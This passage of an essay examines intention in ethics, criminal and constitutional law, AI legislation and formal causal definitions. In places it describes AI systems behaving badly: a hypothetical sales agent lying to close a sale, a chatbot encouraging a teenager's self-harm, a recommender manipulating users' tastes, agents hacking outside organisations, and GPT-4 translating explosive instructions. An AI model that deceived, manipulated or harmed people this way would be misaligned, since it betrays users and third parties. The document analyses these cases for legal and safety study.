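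This resembles the human pattern, but it doesn't show that the models have learned something like double effect. The comparison has the same flaw that led Greene and colleagues to replace the push with a trapdoor. Singh and colleagues suspect that safety training has taught the models to avoid answers that sound violent. Trolley problems are also so common in published writing that a model may be repeating a familiar verdict. The ten models were small or medium-sized, and larger ones may behave differently. A better test of whether intention affects their answers would use unfamiliar stories in which nobody touches the victim, and change only whether the plan requires harming the victim.

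## Intention in law, war and medicine

Courts have to decide what intention means and how to prove it, because someone's freedom may depend on the answer. Some areas of law still require intention, while in others judges or legislators have replaced it with something easier to prove, such as knowledge, carelessness or a harmful effect. These choices are evidence of how rules about intention can work in practice, but not of whether intention makes an act wrong.

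### One killing, four mental states

The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state criminal laws, divides guilty states of mind into four kinds. An example adapted from *Sorting Guilty Minds* (Shen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2011) illustrates them. A man out shooting birds fires his rifle and kills a hiker.

| State of mind | What the man was thinking | Crime |
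|---|---|---|
| Purpose | He wanted the hiker dead | Murder |
| Knowledge | He wanted the bird, but the hiker was in front of it and he was practically certain that the shot would kill him | Murder |
| Recklessness | He saw that the hiker was close to his line of fire, realised he might well kill him and fired anyway | Manslaughter |
| Negligence | He never noticed the hiker, because he was far more careless than a reasonable person would be | Negligent homicide |

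The Code's article on homicide sets out the grades (*Model Penal Code (MPC) Article 210 (Criminal Homicide)*, on the casebook site H2O). A reckless killing also counts as murder if it shows extreme indifference to human life. Recklessness requires an unjustifiable risk, so a surgeon who knowingly attempts a dangerous but necessary operation is not reckless.

Purpose and knowledge correspond roughly to the terror bomber's and the tactical bomber's attitudes to the children's deaths, yet the Code classes both kinds of killing as murder. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Second Draft of Report No. 2* gives the example of an activist who blows up a factory that relies on child labour. She is practically certain that the night guard will die, though she would rather not hurt him. She kills him knowingly, and it is no defence that his death is a side effect. If the tactical bomber escapes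 a murder charge, it is because the law of war justifies his raid, not because he lacks the purpose of killing. The Code does require purpose elsewhere. An accomplice, for instance, must generally aim to promote or facilitate the crime.

### Virtual certainty in English law

England has no criminal code, so judges have had to define the intention required for murder. A murderer must intend to kill or to cause really serious injury, but for decades the courts disagreed about how to treat people who foresaw a death without wanting it. In 1960 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that a man who had driven off with a policeman clinging to his car should be treated as having foreseen whatever a reasonable person would have foreseen. Parliament reversed that rule in 1967.

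The House of Lords adopted a stricter test in *Regina v. Woollin* (1998). Woollin had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to cause serious injury, but the trial judge told the jury that they could still convict him of murder if he had realised there was a "substantial risk" of such injury. The Lords reduced his conviction to manslaughter because this wording blurred the line between intention and recklessness. To convict a defendant of murder when he may not have wanted the result, jurors must be sure that death or serious injury was virtually certain and that he realised this.

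Lord Steyn, who gave the main judgment, accepted that this test might not cover a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the disposal team, because that death is not virtually certain. He thought manslaughter was an adequate charge because it can carry a life sentence.

*Woollin* left some doubt about whether foreseeing a virtually certain death is a kind of intention or only evidence of it. In 2003 the Court of Appeal preferred to treat it as evidence, but saw little practical difference between the two views. The question had mattered more in 2000, when the same court considered whether surgeons could separate conjoined twins. The operation would certainly kill the weaker girl, but without it both would die. All three judges allowed the operation. Two thought that under *Woollin* the surgeons would intend the girl's death, but had a legal justification for causing it. The third thought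 that the surgeons would not intend it.

### What jurors can tell apart

These definitions work only if jurors can apply them. Shen and colleagues wrote 150 very short stories about a man named John. In one, he drops planks on a bike trail and causes two cyclists to crash. Each event had five versions, one for each of the Code's mental states and one in which John was blameless. In one experiment, 201 people read the legal definitions and matched them to John's state of mind. They were right 88% of the time when he was blameless and 78% when he acted purposely, but only 50% for knowledge, 48% for negligence and 40% for recklessness. Guessing would have been right only about 20% of the time.

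In other experiments, people chose how much to punish John on a scale from 0 to 9. They punished purpose most and negligence much less, as the Code assumes. But they punished knowledge and recklessness about equally, even with the definitions in front of them. *The Language of Mens Rea* (Ginther, Shen and colleagues, 2014) tested more than 1,600 other people. Better wording helped them recognise recklessness, but they still did not punish it less than knowledge.

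This is a problem because the line between knowledge and recklessness can have large consequences. In Colorado, a knowing killing carried a mandatory sentence of 16 to 48 years, while a reckless one was manslaughter. But the stories may have exaggerated the problem, because many of the reckless versions said John chose to ignore the risk, which, as Shen and colleagues admit, could have made him seem worse.

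People also punished harm done purposely more than harm done knowingly, although the Code treats the two alike in grading murder. This partly fits double effect, but the experiment, like Cushman's welding stories, did not separate harm as a means from harm as an end.

Real jurors have a harder task because nobody tells them what the defendant was thinking. *The Misjudgment of Criminal Responsibility* reports that mock jurors often chose the most culpable mental state, even in conditions meant to reflect how real jurors judge.

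### Discrimination, bombing and pain relief

American constitutional law relies on a distinction between purpose and knowledge that the law of murder mostly ignores. Massachusetts once gave veterans priority for civil service jobs. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men, so Helen Feeney kept losing jobs to men with lower exam scores. Legislators almost certainly foresaw that the policy would harm women. But in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the policy was unconstitutional discrimination only if legislators chose it at least partly "because of" its harm to women, not merely "in spite of" it.

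Justice Marshall argued in dissent that when a policy excludes women so predictably and so heavily, the state should have to prove that sex played no part in it. His proposal addresses the difficulty of identifying a legislature's intent when its members may vote for the same bill for different reasons. Federal employment law avoids this difficulty in some cases by letting workers challenge a hiring test that excludes one group without a good business reason, even if the employer meant no harm.

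In the law of war, one rule depends on intention and another on expected harm. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977), armies may not target civilians or use violence whose primary purpose is to terrorise them. No military advantage excuses this. An attack on a military target that will also kill civilians is illegal if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage, and commanders must take feasible precautions to reduce that harm. The terror bomber therefore breaks the law even if he kills no more people than the tactical bomber, who may be acting legally.

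Judges usually have to infer a commander's purpose from a pattern of attacks. A United Nations tribunal convicted Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, of conducting a campaign to terrorise civilians. The evidence included repeated sniping and shelling of people going about their daily lives, such as riding trams and attending funerals. A court would have much less evidence of the bomber's purpose in McMahan's story, where the terror bomber flies a single raid against a real military facility.

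In medicine, the leading American case is *Vacco v. Quill* (1997). Doctors argued that New York treated similar patients differently by letting some refuse life support while forbidding doctors to help others end their lives. The Supreme Court upheld the ban. It reasoned partly that a patient who refuses treatment dies of the disease, whereas one who takes a lethal drug dies of the drug. It also relied on intention. A doctor who gives painkillers that may hasten death may aim only to relieve pain, but the Court thought that a doctor who assists a suicide must aim at the patient's death. It cited *Feeney* and quoted another judge's remark that General Eisenhower knew he was sending soldiers to certain death in Normandy, although his purpose was to liberate Europe.

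Justice Stevens agreed with the result but doubted the contrast. He pointed out that a doctor who prescribes a lethal drug may want only to end suffering, and a doctor who disconnects a ventilator may want the patient to die. The Court held only that a state could reasonably draw this line, so it did not have to decide who was right about the ethics. Oregon's voters had already drawn it elsewhere by approving assisted suicide for terminally ill patients.

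The choice of drug can make a doctor's intention fairly easy to prove. In 1992 an English jury convicted Nigel Cox, a hospital consultant, of attempted murder after he injected a dying woman with potassium chloride. The drug can stop the heart but does not relieve pain, so he could not plausibly claim he gave it as a painkiller.

### Three laws on AI

Legislators have also had to decide whether laws about AI should require intention. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to keep people talking, and the chatbot encourages a lonely teenager to hurt himself, though nobody at the company wanted this.

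The company would probably not have broken the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Plural Policy's *HB 149* (2025). The Act forbids developing or deploying AI in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. It also forbids AI systems made with the "sole intent" of violating constitutional rights, a phrase that might not cover a developer who also hoped to make money. On discrimination, it closely follows *Feeney*. It requires an intent to discriminate, and unequal effects alone do not prove that intent. An earlier bill, the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, had covered unlawful "differential treatment or impact".

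Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, gives less weight to what the company wanted. It bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, including those due to age, if the objective "or the effect" is to distort their behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The chatbot might fall under this ban even though nobody intended the harm. The article also bans "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that have the objective or effect of distorting behaviour. This second ban requires a purpose behind the technique, but the harm can be unintended.

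In California, the teenager's family could sue for compensation. *Civil Code section 1714.46*, enacted as Assembly Bill 316, bars anyone who developed, modified or used the AI from arguing in defence that it "autonomously caused the harm". It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The family would still need grounds for holding the company liable. The California Senate Judiciary Committee explains that state law already makes people responsible for harm they cause through wilful acts or a lack of ordinary care.

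The company could still argue that it did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it, or shared the fault with someone else. Foreseeability may be the hardest of these issues, because developers often cannot predict exactly what an AI system will do. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that they should not escape liability just because the particular chain of events was new or obscure.

### Agents without intentions

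Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose a more general solution. They think that current AI programs lack human-like intentions, so a law that requires intention could let people avoid liability by giving their work to a machine. They would therefore have courts presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a law would require purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, courts would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and deployed the program took reasonable care. Where the law already demands more, as with trustees and others who must put a client's interests first, the company would have to meet that higher standard.

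Ayres and Balkin apply this to defamation. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If a language model invents a list of someone's crimes, looking for that state of mind makes no sense. Ayres and Balkin would instead treat the model as a possibly defective product, and ask whether its makers had tested it, filtered its output and warned users. A person who publishes what a model wrote has intentions, so the ordinary rules would mostly apply. But if that person designed the prompt to get defamatory material about a public figure, whether or not it was true, they would treat that purpose as enough to meet the test.

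Ayres and Balkin argue that the law requires a guilty mind before holding human speakers liable partly to protect free speech, since people who fear being sued for honest mistakes may keep quiet. A program does not fear being sued, but its maker does, and might train it to refuse even true criticism of powerful people. They reply that listeners' interests would not justify a weaker standard for AI, but users would still lose some useful information.

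Their presumption about foreseeable consequences also resembles the 1960 English rule that Parliament reversed, under which a court could convict a man of murder for failing to foresee a consequence of his act. Making a company pay compensation on a similar basis is easier to defend, but convicting it of a crime would raise the same objection.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, dispute the premise that AI conduct should not count as intentional. They cite experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and developed strategies. They propose factors for deciding when a court should treat AI conduct as intentional for a particular legal rule, without making the AI a legal person. A court could then distinguish an agent that misquotes a price by mistake from one that misquotes it to close a sale. Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, both cases would depend mainly on how careful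 the company had been.

Either approach needs a person or company to hold responsible. In a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan points out that sometimes there is no identifiable human behind an AI agent. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing the agents themselves to obey the law. But some laws, such as those against fraud, depend on intent, so the designers would need a way to apply that requirement to the agent.

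### Where the AI's share of the fault goes

An AI system cannot pay damages, so if jurors think it was partly at fault, someone else has to bear its share. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how people reassign that share. They gave 199 Americans two stories each about unintended harms, including a fake kidnapping, a leaked manuscript and the deletion of business data. Participants divided the fault between the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one story. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person, and asked participants to divide the fault again without it.

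In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%), at least some of the AI's share of the fault went to the victim or the user, though one might expect the company to take on all of it. For example, if a participant first gave 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI, moving the AI's whole share to the company would raise the company's share to 55%.

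Much of this could be arithmetic. If the participant keeps the others' shares in the same proportions, the victim gets about 12%, the company 47% and the user 41%. After allowing for this rescaling, Nguyen and colleagues still found a shift towards the victim or user in 26 of 95 answers (27%). One participant who began with the figures above ended with 25% for the victim, 30% for the company and 45% for the user, and so assigned the company less fault once the AI was removed.

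The 27% figure may overstate the effect. No comparison group divided the fault a second time with the AI still included, so some of these shifts may be ordinary changes of mind. Two of the four stories also deliberately gave the company no causal role, which makes it less surprising that participants assigned the fault elsewhere.

Even so, such shifts could cost victims money, because in some states a victim who is even slightly at fault cannot recover any damages. Nguyen and colleagues suggest making careless deployers and users jointly liable, so that a victim could collect the full award from whichever of them can pay, but this would not help when fault shifts only to the victim. The study also leaves open what jurors would do if an AI seemed to have chosen a harmful means, as in the 2026 incidents in which AI agents hacked outside organisations.

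### Desert, deterrence and proof

One reason to require intention is that punishment expresses blame, and people deserve less blame for harm they did not mean. Shen and colleagues quote an ancient example, Hammurabi's Code, under which a man who wounded another in a quarrel could swear that he had not done it "wittingly" and pay only the doctor. Compensation has a different purpose, since an injured person has the same medical bills whether someone hurt him deliberately or carelessly. This helps explain why civil courts often require only a lack of care, and why Ayres and Balkin's proposal is more convincing for damages than for prison sentences.

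Deterrence only partly supports making liability depend on intention. Someone who wants to kill may try again if the first attempt fails, so there is good reason to threaten him with a heavy penalty. Requiring intention also reassures everyone else that an honest mistake will not make them criminals. But a company that is liable only for what it intends has less reason to find out what harm its products do. The Texas law partly addresses this by protecting companies from liability for violations they discover through their own testing.

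The main difficulty is often proving intention. Under New Jersey Courts' model instructions for murder trials, jurors can infer a defendant's purpose from what he did and the circumstances, without a witness who heard him state it. This works well for a doctor who injects potassium chloride, but badly for a legislature with mixed motives. With AI, investigators can at least examine a company's records. The Texas attorney general may ask for a description of a system's purpose, the data used to train it and the measures used to evaluate it. Such records can help show what the company was trying to build, but the system may have learned to do something else.

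## Whether a machine can have intentions, and how to define them

If the AI sales agent misquotes a price to close a sale and nobody at the company told it to lie, it is not obvious that the agent itself could have intended to deceive the customer. Philosophers were arguing about the minds of machines long before language models existed, and computer scientists have more recently tried to define intention precisely enough to test for it.

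### Goals that predict behaviour

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three ways of predicting what something will do. A physicist can work from its materials and the laws of physics. Someone who knows what it is for can assume that it works as designed, as people do when they rely on an alarm clock without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. The third way, which Dennett calls the intentional stance, is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. This works well on a chess computer, which will not take your knight if it "knows" that doing so would lose it a rook.

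Dennett claims that anything is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" if this strategy reliably predicts much of its behaviour. On this view, the sales agent intended to deceive if we can predict what it does by ascribing that aim to it, for example that it will quote the true price whenever that would close the sale. The aim is then an attributed goal, one that people ascribe to a system because it explains and predicts what the system does.

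This can seem too easy, since Dennett himself says the strategy works on thermostats, clams and even lightning, which "wants" the best path to the ground. But a thermostat does only one thing, so ascribing a desire to it yields hardly any predictions. The strategy is more useful when a single goal connects many different actions. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies this idea, which philosophers call interpretationism, to programs that use a language model to decide what to do. It describes an agent that held many conversations in a day while a party gradually took shape. Little would connect those conversations without the goal of holding the party.

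In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein examine the internals of language models as well as their behaviour, and argue that the models meet key conditions in several theories of what makes an internal state represent something. But *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that ascribing beliefs to a language model can be much harder than ascribing them to a person or an animal. A few extra sentences of context can change what the model seems to believe. It may also take a description of a situation as an invitation to play a role, so the sales agent may have "believed" that it was in a story about a crooked salesman.

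### Borrowed intentionality

Searle (1980) argues in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that running a program is never enough for a mental state to be about anything. He imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and English rules for matching some symbols with others. He follows the rules so well that his answers look like a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either. Since an intention is about the thing the agent aims at, a computer cannot get intentions just by running a program.

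Some critics reply that the whole room understands Chinese, although the man in it does not. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors, and still not know that a symbol meant "hamburger". His critics can say that the man's ignorance proves nothing about a system he merely operates. Searle thinks this assumes that the system understands Chinese, which is what they need to show.

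Searle argues that people say a thermostat perceives the temperature because tools serve human purposes, and so "in artifacts we extend our own intentionality". If so, the only intentions to judge in the sales case are those of the people who built and used the agent. This explanation works well for a thermostat, whose owner wants a warm house. It works less well for the sales agent, because nobody at the company wanted the customer deceived, so that aim can hardly have come from them. Searle could say that the lie was like a brake failure, which nobody intends. But we would predict the agent's behavior better by expecting it to say whatever closed sales than by expecting it to fail like a brake. People who agree with Searle therefore still need to attribute goals to a system to predict what it will do.

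Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider a related view, that language models only pass on human meaning, much as photocopiers do. They partly defend this view, arguing that even a new sentence can inherit its meaning from the human writing that a model learned from. The view is harder to defend for new reference, as when a model makes up a name for something that nobody has named, because it is unclear which person gave that name its meaning.

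### Sampling and choosing

At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next, and the software usually draws one at random, so the same question can get different answers. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that this variation is not choice. He says a morally responsible agent must be able to commit itself to an action and recognise the action as its own, so its mental states must mean something to the agent itself. Someone who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken, but a thermometer with a wrong reading is only malfunctioning, because the reading means something only to the people who use it. Keshet argues that language models are like the thermometer, even when they write out a chain of thought, because they produce that reasoning in the same way as the rest of their text.

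Keshet is right about randomness. A developer can make a model always output the most likely token, and this does not make it more or less of an agent. But his argument doesn't settle whether the process that sets the probabilities responds to reasons. Keshet says this process reflects statistical patterns in language, and he describes training in which a model learns to predict human text and never samples its own. Developers also train current models by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and the training makes high-scoring ones more likely. What such a model writes depends partly on the results of its earlier answers. This is closer to acting for a result than Keshet's description suggests, though it doesn't show that the model regards anything as its own action.

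Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, asks whether language models converse for reasons, as people do. People ask a question, for example, because they want to know something and think the hearer may be able to tell them. Frankish's question is close to asking whether Anscombe's "Why?" applies to language models.

People's instincts are a poor guide to whether something has intentions. In an experiment by Heider and Simmel, viewers saw chases and fights in an animation of triangles and circles. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) see only weak evidence that language models have real intentions, and they point out that better conversation may only strengthen the illusion. They propose the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues specified goals with some independence. The term does not imply human-like intentions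 or moral responsibility.

The two sides disagree less about the sales agent than they might seem to. Keshet accepts that the agent's statement was false and harmful, but he would blame the designers, deployers and users. Someone can accept Dennett's view without blaming the agent, since a clam can have beliefs without being responsible for them. They could therefore say that the agent intended to deceive, use this to predict what it will do next, and hold only the company responsible.

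### What a definition should cover

In a standard textbook, Shoham and Leyton-Brown call the attempt to define intention formally "the road to hell", according to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that finds no consensus on a definition. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, thinks that the attempt is still worthwhile. Owners want to check that their software does not aim at things that would be crimes if a person did them. An owner who could have run such a check would also find it harder to claim that he did not know what his software was up to. Ashton starts from the law, and his requirements for a definition are roughly these:

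1. The agent must foresee that its action could cause the result.
2. The result need not be likely. An assassin who tries a very long shot and hits his target intended to hit him.
3. What counts is the agent's own view of what its action may cause.
4. Intention does not depend on success.
5. An agent that intends an end also intends the necessary means. An English court held that a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption still intended to corrupt a public official.
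6. An agent can indirectly intend a side effect that it does not want, as when someone blows up an aircraft for the insurance money, knowing that the passengers will die.
7. An agent intends the results of its future actions only if it is committed to those actions.

Ashton expects harmful side effects to be the more common problem with algorithms, because an algorithm may pursue one outcome without common sense about its other effects. He also sees an advantage over human defendants, because experts can examine an algorithm, whereas one English trial judge told jurors that they could not take the top off a man's head and look inside.

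But they may not find a prediction there. Some learning programs, called "model-free", learn which actions tend to earn reward without learning to predict what those actions will cause. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers whether they could meet the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition of intention, which requires a person to want a result, believe that the action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. The definition doesn't require planning, and a program that earns reward for a result could be said to want it. But the paper admits that calling the program's learned habits "beliefs" may be a stretch.

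### Would the agent still do it?

The main formal definitions share the idea that someone intends an outcome if they would stop acting to cause it were it going to happen anyway. Suppose Alice waters her plants to make them grow. She would stop if they would grow just as well without watering, so she intends their growth. Watering also makes the path muddy, but she would keep watering even if the path would be muddy anyway, so the mud is a side effect.

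*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) gives an early formal definition of intention. It represents a decision as a diagram, with arrows from the agent's options to their results and from the results to what the agent values. The intention is a smallest set of results whose removal from the diagram would change the agent's best plan. This definition covers whole plans as well as single actions. For example, someone may send a trolley towards five people because she plans to throw a second switch that will send it onto an empty track.

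They also asked 100 people about 11 trolley cases in which a man called Hank throws the switch. The number of people on each track varied, and in some cases one of them was Hank's brother. People were most likely to say that Hank acted in order to kill when he saved no more lives than he took, or when he sent the trolley towards his brother. A model that gave 80% of the weight to inferred intention and 20% to the number of lives saved matched the average answers with a correlation of 0.97. It had five adjustable settings, but a version with three did almost as well. This is good evidence that people infer aims from choices in roughly this way, at least in trolley cases.

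Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, fix a result in place instead of deleting it. On their definition, an agent intends to affect a set of outcomes if two conditions hold. First, some alternative would be at least as good for the agent if those outcomes came out as the chosen act would make them. Second, no smaller set of outcomes would be enough. (An outcome also counts if it belongs to a larger set that meets both conditions, because people often act for several reasons at once.)

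### The two bombers in numbers

Suppose each bomber values victory at 10 and flying the mission at −1, and either raid is certain to destroy the facility and kill the children. The terror bomber thinks the deaths have a 0.6 chance of making the enemy surrender, and that the loss of the facility will make no difference. The tactical bomber thinks the reverse. Each therefore values his raid at 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5.

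| Option | Terror bomber | Tactical bomber |
|---|---|---|
| Fly | 5 | 5 |
| Stay home | 0 | 0 |
| Stay home, but the children die anyway | 6 | 0 |
| Stay home, but the facility blows up anyway | 0 | 6 |

If the children would die anyway, the terror bomber does better by staying home, because he has the same chance of victory without having to fly. He therefore intends to affect whether they die. The tactical bomber would still fly, because he needs the facility destroyed. He would stay home if the deaths and the destruction of the facility were both going to happen anyway, but the destruction alone would be enough to keep him home, so the second condition excludes the deaths from what he intends. The 2015 method gives the same result: without the deaths in the diagram, the terror bomber has no way to win and stays home, while the tactical bomber still flies.

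Grief does not change these verdicts. If each pilot counts the deaths as a loss of 2, the raid is worth 3 to him. If the children would die anyway, staying home is worth 4 to the terror bomber and −2 to the tactical bomber.

Under the 2018 definition, whether the tactical bomber intends the deaths can depend on whether he is glad of them. Suppose he hates the enemy so much that the deaths are worth 2 to him, which makes the raid worth 7. If the facility would blow up without the raid but the deaths would not occur, staying home would be worth 6, so he would still fly to cause the deaths. He would stay home only if both results were certain without the raid, so the definition implies that he intends both. Bratman would want to know whether the deaths play any part in the bomber's plan, whereas the formal test depends only on whether they would make the flight worthwhile.

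Di Nucci's challenge to Bratman also applies to this definition. If both pilots think that either the deaths or the loss of the facility would give the same 0.6 chance of surrender, their numbers are identical. Each would stay home if either result were going to happen anyway, so the definition implies that both pilots intend both results. The definition bases intentions only on beliefs and values, so it leaves out Bratman's further fact about which route a pilot has settled on.

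The 2018 paper treats blame separately. How blameworthy an agent is for a result depends on how much more likely the act made it, with a reduction if avoiding it would have been burdensome. Both pilots raise the chance of the deaths from 0 to 1, and staying home is less burdensome than flying, so both get the maximum score of 1. Unlike the formula for blame, the formula for praise gives no credit for a good result that the agent did not intend.

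### Outcomes and luck

The 2018 paper has a second step for deciding which outcome an agent intends. The agent must intend to affect the matter, and the outcome must be the best for the agent of those it thinks possible. The terror bomber counts as intending the children's deaths, since his raid can only end in them. But *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) shows that this step can give the wrong answer. It describes a program that chooses videos to maximise viewing time. The program can show people addictive videos, but viewers sometimes fall asleep with the app running, which adds even more viewing time. The 2018 definition implies that the program intends people to "watch" only when they fall asleep, which it cannot influence, and not when it hooks them with addictive videos.

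Ward and colleagues therefore define intention relative to particular circumstances. An agent intentionally causes an outcome in some circumstances if guaranteeing the outcome in those circumstances, and perhaps some others, would make an alternative at least as good as what the agent did. The definition uses the smallest set of circumstances that meets this condition, so a spy who sends false signals to a submarine does not count as intentionally causing it to enter a minefield when the signal fails and the submarine drifts in by chance.

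The rule has an odd result for the terror bomber, who doesn't know whether the enemy will surrender. If the children's deaths were guaranteed only in the circumstances where they would bring surrender, he would stay at home, because staying would then be worth 6. The definition therefore leaves out the circumstances in which the enemy fights on. If the children die and the war continues, it implies that he did not intentionally cause their deaths, although he aimed at them in the same way. This is hard to reconcile with Ashton's fourth requirement, which Ward and colleagues believe they have met. A simple repair is to ask what the pilot, before the raid, intended to affect, as in the first step of the 2018 definition.

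Ward and colleagues do not try to cover indirectly intended side effects, Ashton's sixth requirement. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. Their definition does not count this as intending to destroy the car. A court could still hold him responsible for it, but would need a separate rule about what he knew.

### When looking dead is a separate variable

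The closeness problem returns when someone draws the diagram. Suppose the terror bomber says he only needs the children to look dead. If the diagram has an arrow from the deaths to looking dead and another from looking dead to surrender, then making the deaths certain gives him his chance of victory even if he stays home. Staying home is then worth 6, so he intends the deaths.

But he can also draw the diagram with one arrow from the blast to the deaths and another from the blast to looking dead. If the deaths are certain but the children do not look dead, staying home is worth 0, so he still flies. In this diagram, he intends them to look dead but does not intend to kill them. The numbers are the same in both diagrams, so the formula cannot show which one is right.

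Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same thing in Thomson's Loop case. If the diagram has a variable for the trolley hitting the man, and the hit both kills him and stops the trolley, the person at the switch intends to hit him but not to kill him. If the diagram has no separate variable for the hit, so that the death itself stops the trolley, she intends the death. They suggest the second diagram for someone who cannot imagine the trolley hitting the man without killing him, but many people can imagine that, and so can the terror bomber.

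*Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) develops a different kind of theory, a logic in which someone can intend one thing without intending another that she believes to be equivalent. This avoids treating every foreseen side effect as intended, but it makes the bomber's intention to kill even easier to deny. A bomber who thinks that the children will look dead if and only if they die could intend that they look dead without intending that they die. Fitzpatrick's distinction between causing a harm and constituting it offers a way to choose between diagrams, but it comes from moral philosophy rather than from the mathematics.

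Which intentions we attribute to an agent also depends on the alternatives we consider. In another of the 2018 examples, a man can save two people but ruin his new shoes, save one person and keep his shoes clean, or do nothing. He chooses to save one. If we compare this choice only with doing nothing, he intends just to save that person, but if we also compare it with saving two, he intends to protect his shoes as well. This seems right, but someone has to decide to include saving two in the comparison.

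### Testing a game player and a chatbot

An outsider usually cannot see which diagram, if any, an AI system uses, so Ward and colleagues add a version of the test that needs only behaviour. The tester makes an outcome certain, and if the system changes what it does, the outcome was part of its reason. A commander could test the two bombers this way by telling each that the hospital burned down last night with everyone inside. Ward and colleagues prove that this test agrees with their definition of intention under two conditions, which real systems meet only roughly: the system always finds the best response to a change, and it departs from a given alternative only when doing so is strictly better.

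They apply it to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to collect a coin. Researchers had trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put a coin directly in front of this agent, it still ran to the end of the level, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it did not intend to get the coin. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, went for the coin wherever it was. With a coin directly in front of it, this agent no longer headed for the end of the level, so they conclude that it did intend to get the coin. The test is approximate because the agent still has to collect the coin in front of it, but it distinguishes two agents that would behave alike on the original levels.

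Ward and colleagues then tried the test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the message added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin if he was not allergic to it. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get him to seek help.

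They also instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, and stopped if the user mentioned a banana at the start, but kept hinting if he mentioned an apple instead. In another version, they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it needed "monkey" first, and it moved on to the fruit once the user had said it. Getting the user to say "monkey" was therefore a means of getting him to say "banana".

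Their last example shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken at face value, the refusal means GPT-4 had intended to teach him how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what it was translating until the user named it, in which case it didn't intend to teach him. Or it may have known all along and given more weight to avoiding harm once the user mentioned the explosive, in which case teaching him may have been intentional.

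The example shows a general weakness in testing language models this way. Telling the commander's pilots about the fire changes one belief, but adding a sentence to a prompt can change how a model interprets its situation, what role it plays and which of its learned behaviors apply. These were also single demonstrations, so they show how the test works, not how often GPT-4 behaves this way. A tester would need many differently worded prompts, including some that add a sentence without making the outcome certain.

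People who think only humans have intentions can also use the test. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies it to design. If causing an outcome is the reason for an algorithm's structure, that outcome counts as intentional, regardless of what happens inside the algorithm.

### Taking away the incentive

Developers can also use these diagrams to build systems that have no reason to use certain things as means. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) consider what they call delicate parts of the world, such as the tastes and political beliefs of people who use a recommendation program. Specifying which beliefs the program should encourage is hard, and the program could easily do harm by manipulating them. A program rewarded for viewing time has an incentive to manipulate its users, because people with more predictable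 tastes are easier to keep watching.

In their method, the developers choose a default action, such as making no recommendation, and work out how people's tastes would develop after it. They then score every other action as if tastes had developed that way, whatever the action would really do to them, and train the program to maximise this score. Changing people's tastes no longer raises the program's score, so in the diagram no path leads from its action through people's tastes to its score. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if such a path runs through that outcome, so a program that maximises this score does not intend to change anyone's tastes.

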